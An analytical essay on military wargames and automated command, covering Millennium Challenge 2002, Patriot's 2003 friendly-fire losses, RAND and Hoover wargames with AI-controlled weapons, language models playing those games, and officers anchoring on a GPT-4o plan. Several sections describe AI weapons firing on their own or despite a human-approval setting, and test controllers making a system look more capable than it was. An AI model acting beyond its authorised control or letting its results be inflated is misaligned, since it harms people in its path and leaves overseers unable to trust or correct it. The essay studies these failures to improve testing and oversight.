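Kernan and Cash answered the criticism at the Pentagon on September 17. Their best argument was the timetable. Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and about 17 days in total, because the services needed the equipment for real operations. If Red had contaminated a landing area with a persistent chemical agent, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, so he refused to let Red use chemical weapons.

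Control had given Red different reasons at the time. On July 29 the exercise director told Van Riper that a chemical attack did not suit the character he was playing. On August 1 control refused again because Blue's response would have required a higher security classification than the game had. All three explanations may be true, but the July 29 one is the most worrying for a test of this kind, because control was deciding what an enemy would be willing to do, and Blue was supposed to work that out as part of its assessment.

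The game was also meant to provide training. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and Kernan did not want to waste the troops' time. A blog series on the game, *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), quotes General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking whether it was better for the ships' crews to be killed on the first day and sit idle for 13 more, or to come back to life and get 13 more days of experiment. That is a good reason to refloat a fleet, as the Midway umpires did with the carrier Kaga, but it would not justify changing the record of what sank it.

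Third, Kernan argued that the models had made Blue's fleet too easy to hit. The live amphibious ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved the rest of the fleet in with them. The Navy complained that it would normally fight from over the horizon. The simulated ships' self-defence systems also began firing at airliners and merchant vessels, so the staff turned those systems off.

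These faults make the figure of 19 ships unreliable, but they do not show that control's figure of four was better. The expert had reconsidered the losses after learning that the models did not let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. Removing every hit from those missiles would have saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam. This correction dealt with only part of Kernan's complaint, since it left the fleet close to shore.

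Other artificial conditions helped Blue. Before play began, the exercise controllers had stopped Red from laying mines and from firing on ships as they arrived. Blue also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had been delivered a year early.

Finally, Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. An experimenter has to fix some conditions, and if the aim was to see how quickly a staff could plan a raid, the controllers could reasonably create a reason for one. But the main hypothesis was about beating a determined enemy, and the controllers could not test that after they had taken over the enemy's decisions.

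Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, though he regretted having used the words "free play". Joint Forces Command conceded more in its 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which became public about a decade later. Zenko quotes its admission that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". In the same report, the organisers called the event their "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

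The command acknowledged some of the failure. At the briefing, Kernan said that effects-based operations and Operational Net Assessment were not ready, and he recommended the shared network and a permanent joint headquarters instead. When a reporter asked whether Blue had ever decided faster than Red, Cash said yes, but only weakly, and added that Blue had found it very difficult by military means. That was a poor result for a concept built on speed. Not all coverage included these caveats. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" new concepts.

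### What the game anticipated

Jones argues that Red's victory foreshadowed the problems American forces met after they invaded Iraq in 2003 and in later wars. He is right in general terms, because the game showed that an opponent with simple equipment could surprise a force that relied on its technology, and American troops soon faced such opponents. But the game's most famous event, the destruction of the fleet, did not forecast the invasion of Iraq, where nothing like it happened.

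Blue's staff could have learned some of these lessons without a $250 million game. Friedman pointed out in October 2002 that the Taliban had switched to messengers in Afghanistan after realising their radios were not secure. The Soviet Union had disguised the start of its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as an exercise, much as Red disguised its attack as routine activity. Losing to such tactics may still have made the lessons harder to dismiss. Bell called the defeat a "eureka" moment and later estimated that he had set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to challenge a commander's plans.

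Friedman also saw a weakness in Red's use of couriers, who are good for handing out orders before a planned attack but much slower than radio once the situation changes. He thought a more agile force should still be able to exploit the delay. Nobody learned whether Van Riper could have kept fighting this way, because control began directing his forces two days after the attack. The game therefore gives much better evidence about a surprise first strike than about a long campaign against a networked force.

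Cockburn, in *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, likens Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's current effort to connect its forces with the help of AI, to Operational Net Assessment. The ambitions are similar, but Operational Net Assessment was a database that people assembled by hand, and its failure does not show that a modern system would fail too. Better software might have noticed that Red was rehearsing an attack, but the staff would still have had to believe the warning and act on it. Millennium Challenge is a reason to test the staff's response separately from the software.

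### When the sponsor runs the test

Joint Forces Command developed the concepts, ran the game and judged the results. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that staff responsible for the concepts oversaw control, Red and Blue, and that the command had replaced independent analysts who, after smaller trials, recommended scrapping the concepts. Both men belonged to a red team that supported the game, so they knew it well but were also parties to the dispute. They want sponsors to keep concept developers out of both control and analysis.

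This arrangement could spoil the test without anyone being dishonest. Control usually had a practical reason for intervening, such as too few night staff or an aircraft booking. It refused Red permission to shoot down a transport plane because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment was short of memory. Each decision might have been acceptable alone, but together they removed the opponent that the concepts were supposed to defeat. An independent director with authority over the timetable could have ended the test on July 29 and run the remaining weeks openly as training, which is how Van Riper thought the whole event should be described.

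It is especially easy for control to help a command system by accident, because control knows everything the system is meant to discover. If control tells a staff where the enemy is after the staff's sensors have failed to find him, the staff can practise planning a raid, but analysts cannot credit the sensors with finding the target. The same applies to an AI that recommends targets. Someone outside the sponsor's organisation should keep the system's original output and a dated list of everything control later supplied or changed, so that analysts can tell which successes were the system's own. Kernan preferred to test concepts in simulation, where the staff could stop, reset and try again without keeping troops waiting.

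## Patriot in 2003: a failure seen in exercises and one that training hid

Seven months after Millennium Challenge ended, the United States invaded Iraq with Patriot, an air defence system that could classify a target and fire at it almost without human help. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Exercises had exposed some of the weaknesses behind these deaths, which makes Patriot the clearest link between exercise findings and a real failure of automated command. Its software followed fixed rules, but its crews still had to decide quickly whether to trust its output.

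### How Patriot engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where two operators watch symbols move across a screen. When the radar detects an object, the software uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it as a type of target, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

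*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system holds its fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step.

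### Three incidents in eleven days

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several problems that occurred together. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded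 it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The ministry's figure is probably better, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. It also makes the shot look more avoidable, because the inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

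A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, hurting no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, so nobody was there to stop it.

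After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. Units therefore kept their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On April 2, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track over central Iraq. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, instead found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

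The official account differs on whether anyone meant to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a US Central Command summary in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each site's report made operators at the other sites more confident. But two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If Hawley is right, the commanders' new safeguard failed because an officer forgot, or never knew, which mode the batteries were in.

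### What exercises had already shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, made three main findings about these incidents:

- The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.
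- Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were a poor match for this war. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

Other evidence supports the first finding. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive noted that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region, partly because too many queries had overloaded their transponders. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot had already targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in an exercise in April 2002. Operational tests had also revealed classification errors, which, according to Hawley, developers never fully fixed and crews did not learn about in training.

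This is better evidence of foresight than the games before Midway or Vietnam provide. The IFF failures involved real equipment, so they did not depend on an umpire's judgement, and the same weakness appeared repeatedly before the war. The exercises had shown that friendly aircraft would often fail to identify themselves and that Patriot might then attack them, but they did not predict these particular incidents. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power, whereas the transponders in the exercises had too many queries to answer. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

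### Why the mix of targets matters

During the 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board calls this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. Several of the 60 deployed batteries could observe the same aircraft, so the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

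A calculation shows why this mix is dangerous. Suppose a classifier recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. This error rate and the exercise in the table are hypothetical, but the war column uses the real numbers of flights and missiles.

| | Missile-heavy exercise | War like that of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 100 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 20 | 41,000 |
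| Correct missile alarms | 100 | 9 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.02 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 0.02% | 82% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. With *m* missiles, *f* friendly flights and a false alarm rate of *e*, the share of alarms that are real is *m* / (*m* + *ef*). In the exercise, *ef* is so small that the chance of finishing without a false alarm is 98 per cent, and a crew that fires at every alarm will almost certainly get a perfect score. If the same crew does this in the war, about four of every five targets it fires at will be friendly.

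The real system, including its crews, did much better than this. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. Yet those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets that American batteries engaged. At one loss per 20,500 sorties, and if every flight carried the same independent risk, an exercise would need about 61,000 friendly flights to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such loss.

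No exercise could include that many flights, but real errors are more likely when a transponder is broken or an aircraft is descending towards a battery, and designers can include many such cases. This would show them how crews handle a false alarm, though not how often one would occur in war.

Making Patriot less likely to fire also carries a risk, because a missed missile could kill many soldiers. The board judged that the system had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times why Patriot was shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. But a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles. The British inquiry addressed the Tornado's case more directly when it found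 that the software should have used narrower criteria, based on Iraq's known weapons.

### What training did to vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the official investigations, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

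They concluded that the Army had encouraged automation bias. Patriot's culture taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Official investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", which rewarded crews for following a routine rather than working out what they were seeing. According to the Army briefing, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. Automation made this worse by turning operators into monitors, and people are poor at watching for a rare fault during long, uneventful periods.

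The drills also made crews look more capable than they were. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that specialists compare the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle situations that were what they appeared to be. It also warns that trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to game it. A commander could therefore see good results from a crew that had never had to doubt the software. The Army's board of inquiry later decided that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

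Hawley's research is a case study that began after the incidents. It did not compare crews trained in different ways, so it cannot show that better training would have saved either aircraft. Hawley also had a stake in the findings, because he had written an unpublished paper in 1992 warning the Army about its reliance on automatic mode. An investigator who read it after the war told him it had "predicted everything that happened", but Hawley thinks specialists in his field can predict only the kinds of error people will make with automation, not when or how often. The British inquiry, which had no stake in his warning, also listed crew training among the causes of the Tornado's loss.

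### Whether later training improved

The Army added oversight of firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that crews still did not stay in their posts long enough to master them. Hawley and Mares had also warned that adding copies of the 2003 incidents would not be enough, because the next surprise might look different. The Defense Science Board wanted scenarios that would surprise the crews.

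Test results suggest that the improvement was limited. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct problems from the war, and Hawley reports that attacks on friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, later found that the system's complexity had outgrown its operators' abilities and training. After a test that ended in January 2013, DOT&E again judged training inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had transferred many experienced operators out of the test unit, which may have worsened that result. But a later DOT&E report repeated the finding and added that there was no money to fix the problem. DOT&E reached the same verdict after tests that ended in November 2017.

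The office had recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would bring the mix of targets closer to that of a real war. It had also recommended launching targets without announcing them, which would test whether a crew stays alert when it does not know that an attack is coming.

Little public evidence shows whether crews have improved since then. DOT&E's full report on the 2017 tests is classified, and later friendly-fire incidents are inconclusive. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that a fighter pilot, rather than a ground battery, may have shot them down.

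## Human players given autonomous weapons: the RAND and Hoover games

In 2003 American commanders had to decide how far to let the Patriot missile system fire by itself, and they tightened control over it after it killed two British airmen. Human players have since faced a similar decision in several wargames with imaginary AI-controlled weapons. These games can show how much freedom experienced people would give such a weapon, and what they would do after it killed someone by mistake.

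### RAND's crisis at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is a study by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. It examines how deterrence, which has always meant people trying to dissuade other people, changes when machines make some of the decisions. Part of its evidence comes from a wargame set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. The lead author, Yuna Wong, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a crisis escalate just as fast.

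Players could change how much autonomy their forces had. China also had Laoshi, a central AI that supported its commanders' decisions. No such system existed, so its behaviour in the game reflected what people thought such an AI might do. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews aboard much of its fleet, while the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on unmanned ships and aircraft.

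According to an account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, the crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, which did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched.

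China next attempted a blockade, and its AI sent a single destroyer to close one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine.

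These were the first deaths in the game. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but of the human deaths Wong recalled, "It was a different game after that." China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

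RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The events of the game are better evidence of the danger of misunderstanding. The Americans could not tell what the blockade was for, and a slower one would have been just as puzzling. China may have thought its attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody was aboard. The allies also had time to judge China's conduct unacceptable before they sank the submarine. Speed is more likely to have mattered in the missile exchange, when people had already died.

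RAND also infers from the game that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop and think, and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. It expects the reverse when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. This is plausible, but the game cannot separate the two causes, because China differed from the allies in both respects, as well as in its aims and players. To find out which difference mattered, RAND would have needed games in which only one of them changed.

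The allies took the cautious, less escalatory approach, but this left them reacting to China, which largely decided when the crisis would get worse. A commander who wants people to approve every step may therefore have to accept a slower response.

### Autonomy as a signal

RAND's players used the autonomy settings to show resolve. If a government convinces its enemy that its ships will fire automatically, the enemy will expect nobody to back down at the last moment. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026), describes a version of this idea by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. In it, President Kennedy could have programmed the ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to pass.

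The signal works only if the enemy notices and believes it. A software setting is harder to see than a steering wheel on the road, and an enemy may doubt that a government has really given up control. When the allies made their missile defences autonomous near the Senkakus, China did not visibly react, so it is hard to say whether the signal had any effect. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

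The study suggests that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but also that an ally may not see a switch to unmanned forces as a weaker commitment. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games, as well as tests of whether new weapons make escalation more likely. It also suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, for which Patriot's record is an obvious starting point.

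### Rules in place of an AI

In a second RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to represent a much smaller battle, between an American and a Russian company, units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers. Players fought one baseline game and one with AI, which included armed robotic vehicles, some driven remotely and some fully autonomous, and vehicles whose AI gave their crews a better picture of the battlefield.

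The designers wrote the AI's abilities and weaknesses into the rules and combat tables, which made their assumptions easy to inspect. If an engineer thought a vehicle could spot targets too easily, the designers could change a number and play again. But in the larger RAND game, it would be harder to say which assumption produced the single-ship blockade.

But when a game uses rules to represent an AI, some findings only repeat the rules. The players found the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles easier to exploit than those of autonomous or manned ones. The rules included enemy jamming, which can cut the radio link that a remotely operated vehicle depends on. The designers had therefore built in this weakness, though the game did show that it mattered in a fight.

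The players' tactics were more informative. Although no rule required it, players sent the robotic vehicles ahead to scout and often used them explicitly as bait, which a commander would be much less willing to do with a crewed vehicle. They also discussed throughout what the vehicles could and couldn't do, and changed their tactics as a result. Tarraf and colleagues thought the main benefit was that soldiers and engineers could work out together what a future system would need and which limits its makers should fix before commanders would accept it.

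### The Hoover Institution's US-China game

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, designed its game as an experiment in which many teams faced the same crisis. The players' briefing, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the game in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed what looks like an invasion, and an American carrier group has sailed towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats of China's maritime militia crowd the American ships, and one boat fires on a helicopter without hurting anyone. The American commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI defence system.

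This system connects the weapons of the whole carrier group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed all its tests but has never operated in a crisis. It can fire by itself or wait for human approval. Full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective because it can engage targets faster. According to the briefing, crews are also overworked and the existing defences cannot keep up, which gives players a strong reason to use the new weapon.

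The players take the roles of senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defence, who advise the president. He gives them three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. They must agree on the outcome they want and on orders for the fleet. The menu of seven orders, from which a team can choose several, ranges from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Three orders concern control of the weapons:

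- the AI chooses the targets and fires;
- the AI chooses the targets and a person decides whether to fire;
- a person does both.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or universities, who played in 48 teams. The researchers randomly varied what each team learned about the weapon. The president then used the weapon whatever the teams had advised. Three days and hundreds of incidents later, a destroyer in the AI system opened fire on militia boats and caused significant Chinese casualties. The game's controllers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. Each team then planned a response to one of two versions of China, also assigned at random.

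| What the researchers varied | First version | Second version | Effect on human teams' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy in assessing threats | 70–85% | 95–99% | None detected |
| Crew training | Computer-based training for all, hands-on training for some | Thorough training, with the system also tested under stress much like that of the crisis | None detected |
| China's response to the deaths | Claims the seas around Taiwan and control of its air traffic | Condemns the United States but calls for calm | Detected |

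The misfire is a scripted failure. The president ignored the teams' advice, so every team faced the same kind of disaster in the second move, but a team's first decision had no effect on what happened next.

### The 2025 session

Hoover has continued to run the game, and in autumn 2025 Keating took part in a session in Washington. This time the players, who were congressional or policy staff from both parties and specialists on China, took the roles of Chinese generals advising President Xi Jinping, and the new AI system belonged to China. Keating's group learned that the system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, they decided to switch it on but require a human order before it fired.

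A few days later in the game, the system fired on an American ship anyway and killed several Americans. US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Washington was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Every group in the session had chosen to keep a human in the loop, and none changed its mind as the crisis worsened.

In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating drew two lessons from this. The worrying one was that people in a confusing crisis have a strong incentive to hand some of the work to a machine, as his own group did. The more reassuring one was that nobody trusted the machine enough to let it fire alone. He also noticed that players regarded automation itself as a form of escalation. RAND's players had used autonomy as a deliberate signal, but an opponent might also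 feel provoked by an autonomous setting chosen only to save time.

The unanimous choice came from one session with a self-selected group of Americans imagining how Chinese generals think. They had time to talk, and no real ships were at risk. Their choice shows that such people would want a human to approve each shot, but not how carefully a tired officer would check the hundredth recommendation of the night, which is closer to the problem that Patriot crews faced.

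If the system needed a human order to fire, the script also raises the question of whether someone approved the shot or the safeguard failed. Either could happen. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18's loss in 2003, an officer who meant only to ready the launchers caused Patriot to fire. But players who don't know what went wrong can't judge whether their safeguard was a bad idea or just badly built.

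### Why the null result is weak evidence

The 2024 experiment was too small to show that experts do not care how accurate an autonomous weapon is or how well its crew has trained. Although 214 people played, each team gave one joint answer, so there were only 48 independent results. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, about 24 heard that the weapon was highly accurate and 24 heard that it was less so.

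Suppose that accuracy really did matter a great deal. Of all the teams that might ever play, 50 per cent would let the less accurate AI choose targets, but 80 per cent would let the more accurate one do so. With 24 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to another, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 24) ≈ 0.131.

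The true difference of 0.30 is therefore about 2.30 standard errors. By the usual convention, researchers report an effect only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because the observed difference varies by chance, the experiment would detect this very large effect only about 63 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, that takes 36 teams per group, and by a slightly more cautious one it takes 39, or 78 teams in all. Smaller differences take far more teams to detect. If the true figures were 50 and 65 per cent, an experiment with 24 teams per group would find the difference less than one time in five, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 170 per group.

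The finding about China's posture is consistent with this. The researchers detected it with the same 48 teams, which suggests the effect was large, and the two versions of China were very different. In one, Xi gives a secret speech saying the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the seas and skies around it. In the other, China calls for calm and its militia boats withdraw. The accuracy condition was only one figure in a long briefing, and some players may hardly have noticed it.

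There may also be a good reason why accuracy made no difference. If the AI had to assess 300 approaching boats and aircraft over three days, it would make 45 to 90 mistakes at 70 to 85 per cent accuracy, and 3 to 15 at 95 to 99 per cent. A careful official might refuse to let either version fire on its own near Chinese boats. The briefing also did not separate missed threats from false alarms, which are very different mistakes for someone trying to avoid a war. And if nearly every team kept a human in the loop, as in 2025, better accuracy could have done little to change that choice.

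The result on training calls for even more caution, because the players were officials in Washington and the trained sailors were imaginary. At most, the game tested whether officials are more willing to use a weapon when told that its crew is well trained. It did not test whether training helps a crew notice the weapon's errors, which was the main concern after the Patriot incidents.

The null result of the smaller CSIS game adds little support, because that game concerned a rival's AI rather than a weapon the players controlled.

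### The same game played by language models

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their game to three language models from OpenAI: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model received the briefing and descriptions of the players, and wrote a discussion among a team of six, followed by the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each configuration, covering every combination of accuracy, training and Chinese posture.

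The researchers compared how often the models and the human teams chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the human frequency on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with just 48 human teams, they may have missed some real differences.

The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it chose to fire on nearby Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models. It was also more likely to let the AI weapon fire by itself. An official choosing a model to stand in for human players would care more about those two decisions than about whether the model ordered domestic intelligence work as often as people did.

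GPT-3.5 became about 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives and ships, which came first on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not become more likely to fire, but they chose some hold-fire orders less often.

The researchers described every player on the team a model was imitating as a "strict pacifist" in one test and an "aggressive sociopath" in another. This made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices in either move. With 80 games in each configuration, a difference of 30 points would almost certainly have shown up if the games were independent, so this null result is much stronger than the one for the human teams. Repeated games with one model are less independent than games with separate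 groups of people, but a change from pacifists to sociopaths should still have had an obvious effect.

The simulated discussions may help to explain this. The players made short speeches in turn and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players must argue. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". Yet the discussions affected the decisions. Models that wrote longer discussions tended to choose more actions and to act more aggressively than models that went straight to an answer.

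The study's measure of aggression is crude, as its designers partly acknowledge by calling the classification subjective. In the first move, an order for humans to choose every target and approve every shot counts as aggressive. In the second, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, and intelligence gathering counts as aggressive. The frequencies of particular orders, such as firing on Chinese vessels, are easier to interpret.

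All three models have long been superseded, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model would do in the same role. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write better discussions. Their comparison is still a reason not to judge a simulated player by how often its choices match those of real players, because a model can choose many of the same actions as a team of experts without responding to the characteristics that distinguish one team from another.

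### What a scripted misfire can measure

The Hoover design is good for studying how people delegate. A researcher can change one fact about a weapon, ask many teams how much authority to give it, and compare their answers. With more teams, the game could show whether officials delegate more when test results improve or insist on human approval however accurate the weapon becomes.

Wargaming can also show, within limits, how people respond after a failure. All 48 teams had to deal with deaths caused by the AI weapon, so the researchers could compare how they reacted to a hostile China and to a calmer one. They could not tell whether people react differently when a machine is at fault, because no team was told that a human officer had fired on the boats by mistake.

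China's side of the crisis was scripted too. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game at George Mason University, adapted from one at Stanford, in which a Red team played China. Red faced two American security councils, one made up of people and one run by generative AI. It was willing to act more aggressively against the AI council, apparently because that council seemed inclined to avoid a confrontation. The institute warned that the Americans playing China may have projected their own way of thinking onto it. Still, the game suggests that an opponent who learns how an AI behaves may try to exploit that behavior, a danger that a game with a scripted opponent would miss.

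Because the misfire was scripted, it cannot show how often such a weapon would fail, and the accuracy figures were part of the scenario, not measurements of a real system. The game also cannot show why an AI would fail, because the Hoover script gives no cause for the misfire. The weapon could have mistaken fishing boats for attackers, followed badly written rules of engagement, or pursued a goal its commanders had not intended. In a real crisis, commanders would need to know the cause at once, because every other ship in the carrier group would be running the same system. Yet the menu for the second move, which included economic sanctions, cyber operations and a military draft, had no option to switch the weapon off. A team that thought of doing so could write it into its overall plan.

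## Officers planning with a real language model

In Hoover's crisis game, the designers decided in advance that the AI weapon would misfire. At the US Army War College in July 2025, officers worked with a real language model, so nobody had scripted its mistakes. The US Air Force ran trials that year to see whether AI could plan faster than people. Within months the United States was fighting Iran with AI-assisted targeting, and on the first day of the war an American missile hit a school in Minab.

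### Two games at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two games in which players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The July 18 game was part of a course for officers who staff the Army's regional headquarters, and it concerned US Army Pacific.

Earlier trials had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using Donovan at first. Once allowed to use it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked it for a solution. The resulting plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players stayed close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Thirty minutes into play, they realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. Even then, one player defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the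 game because of the delay in changing the plan.

People also become attached to a colleague's first idea, and Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that got the same bad plan from a person. The game therefore cannot show how much of the anchoring the machine caused. The player's remark is better evidence of automation bias, because the player cited the machine's approval after the team had found the fault. But it was only one remark, and the team did find the fault.

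The faulty plan fits other evidence about Donovan. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found it weak at calculation and geographic reasoning, and blamed the Army's purchasing process for slowing improvements. Anyone can check for such weaknesses without a wargame by giving the system supply problems with known answers.

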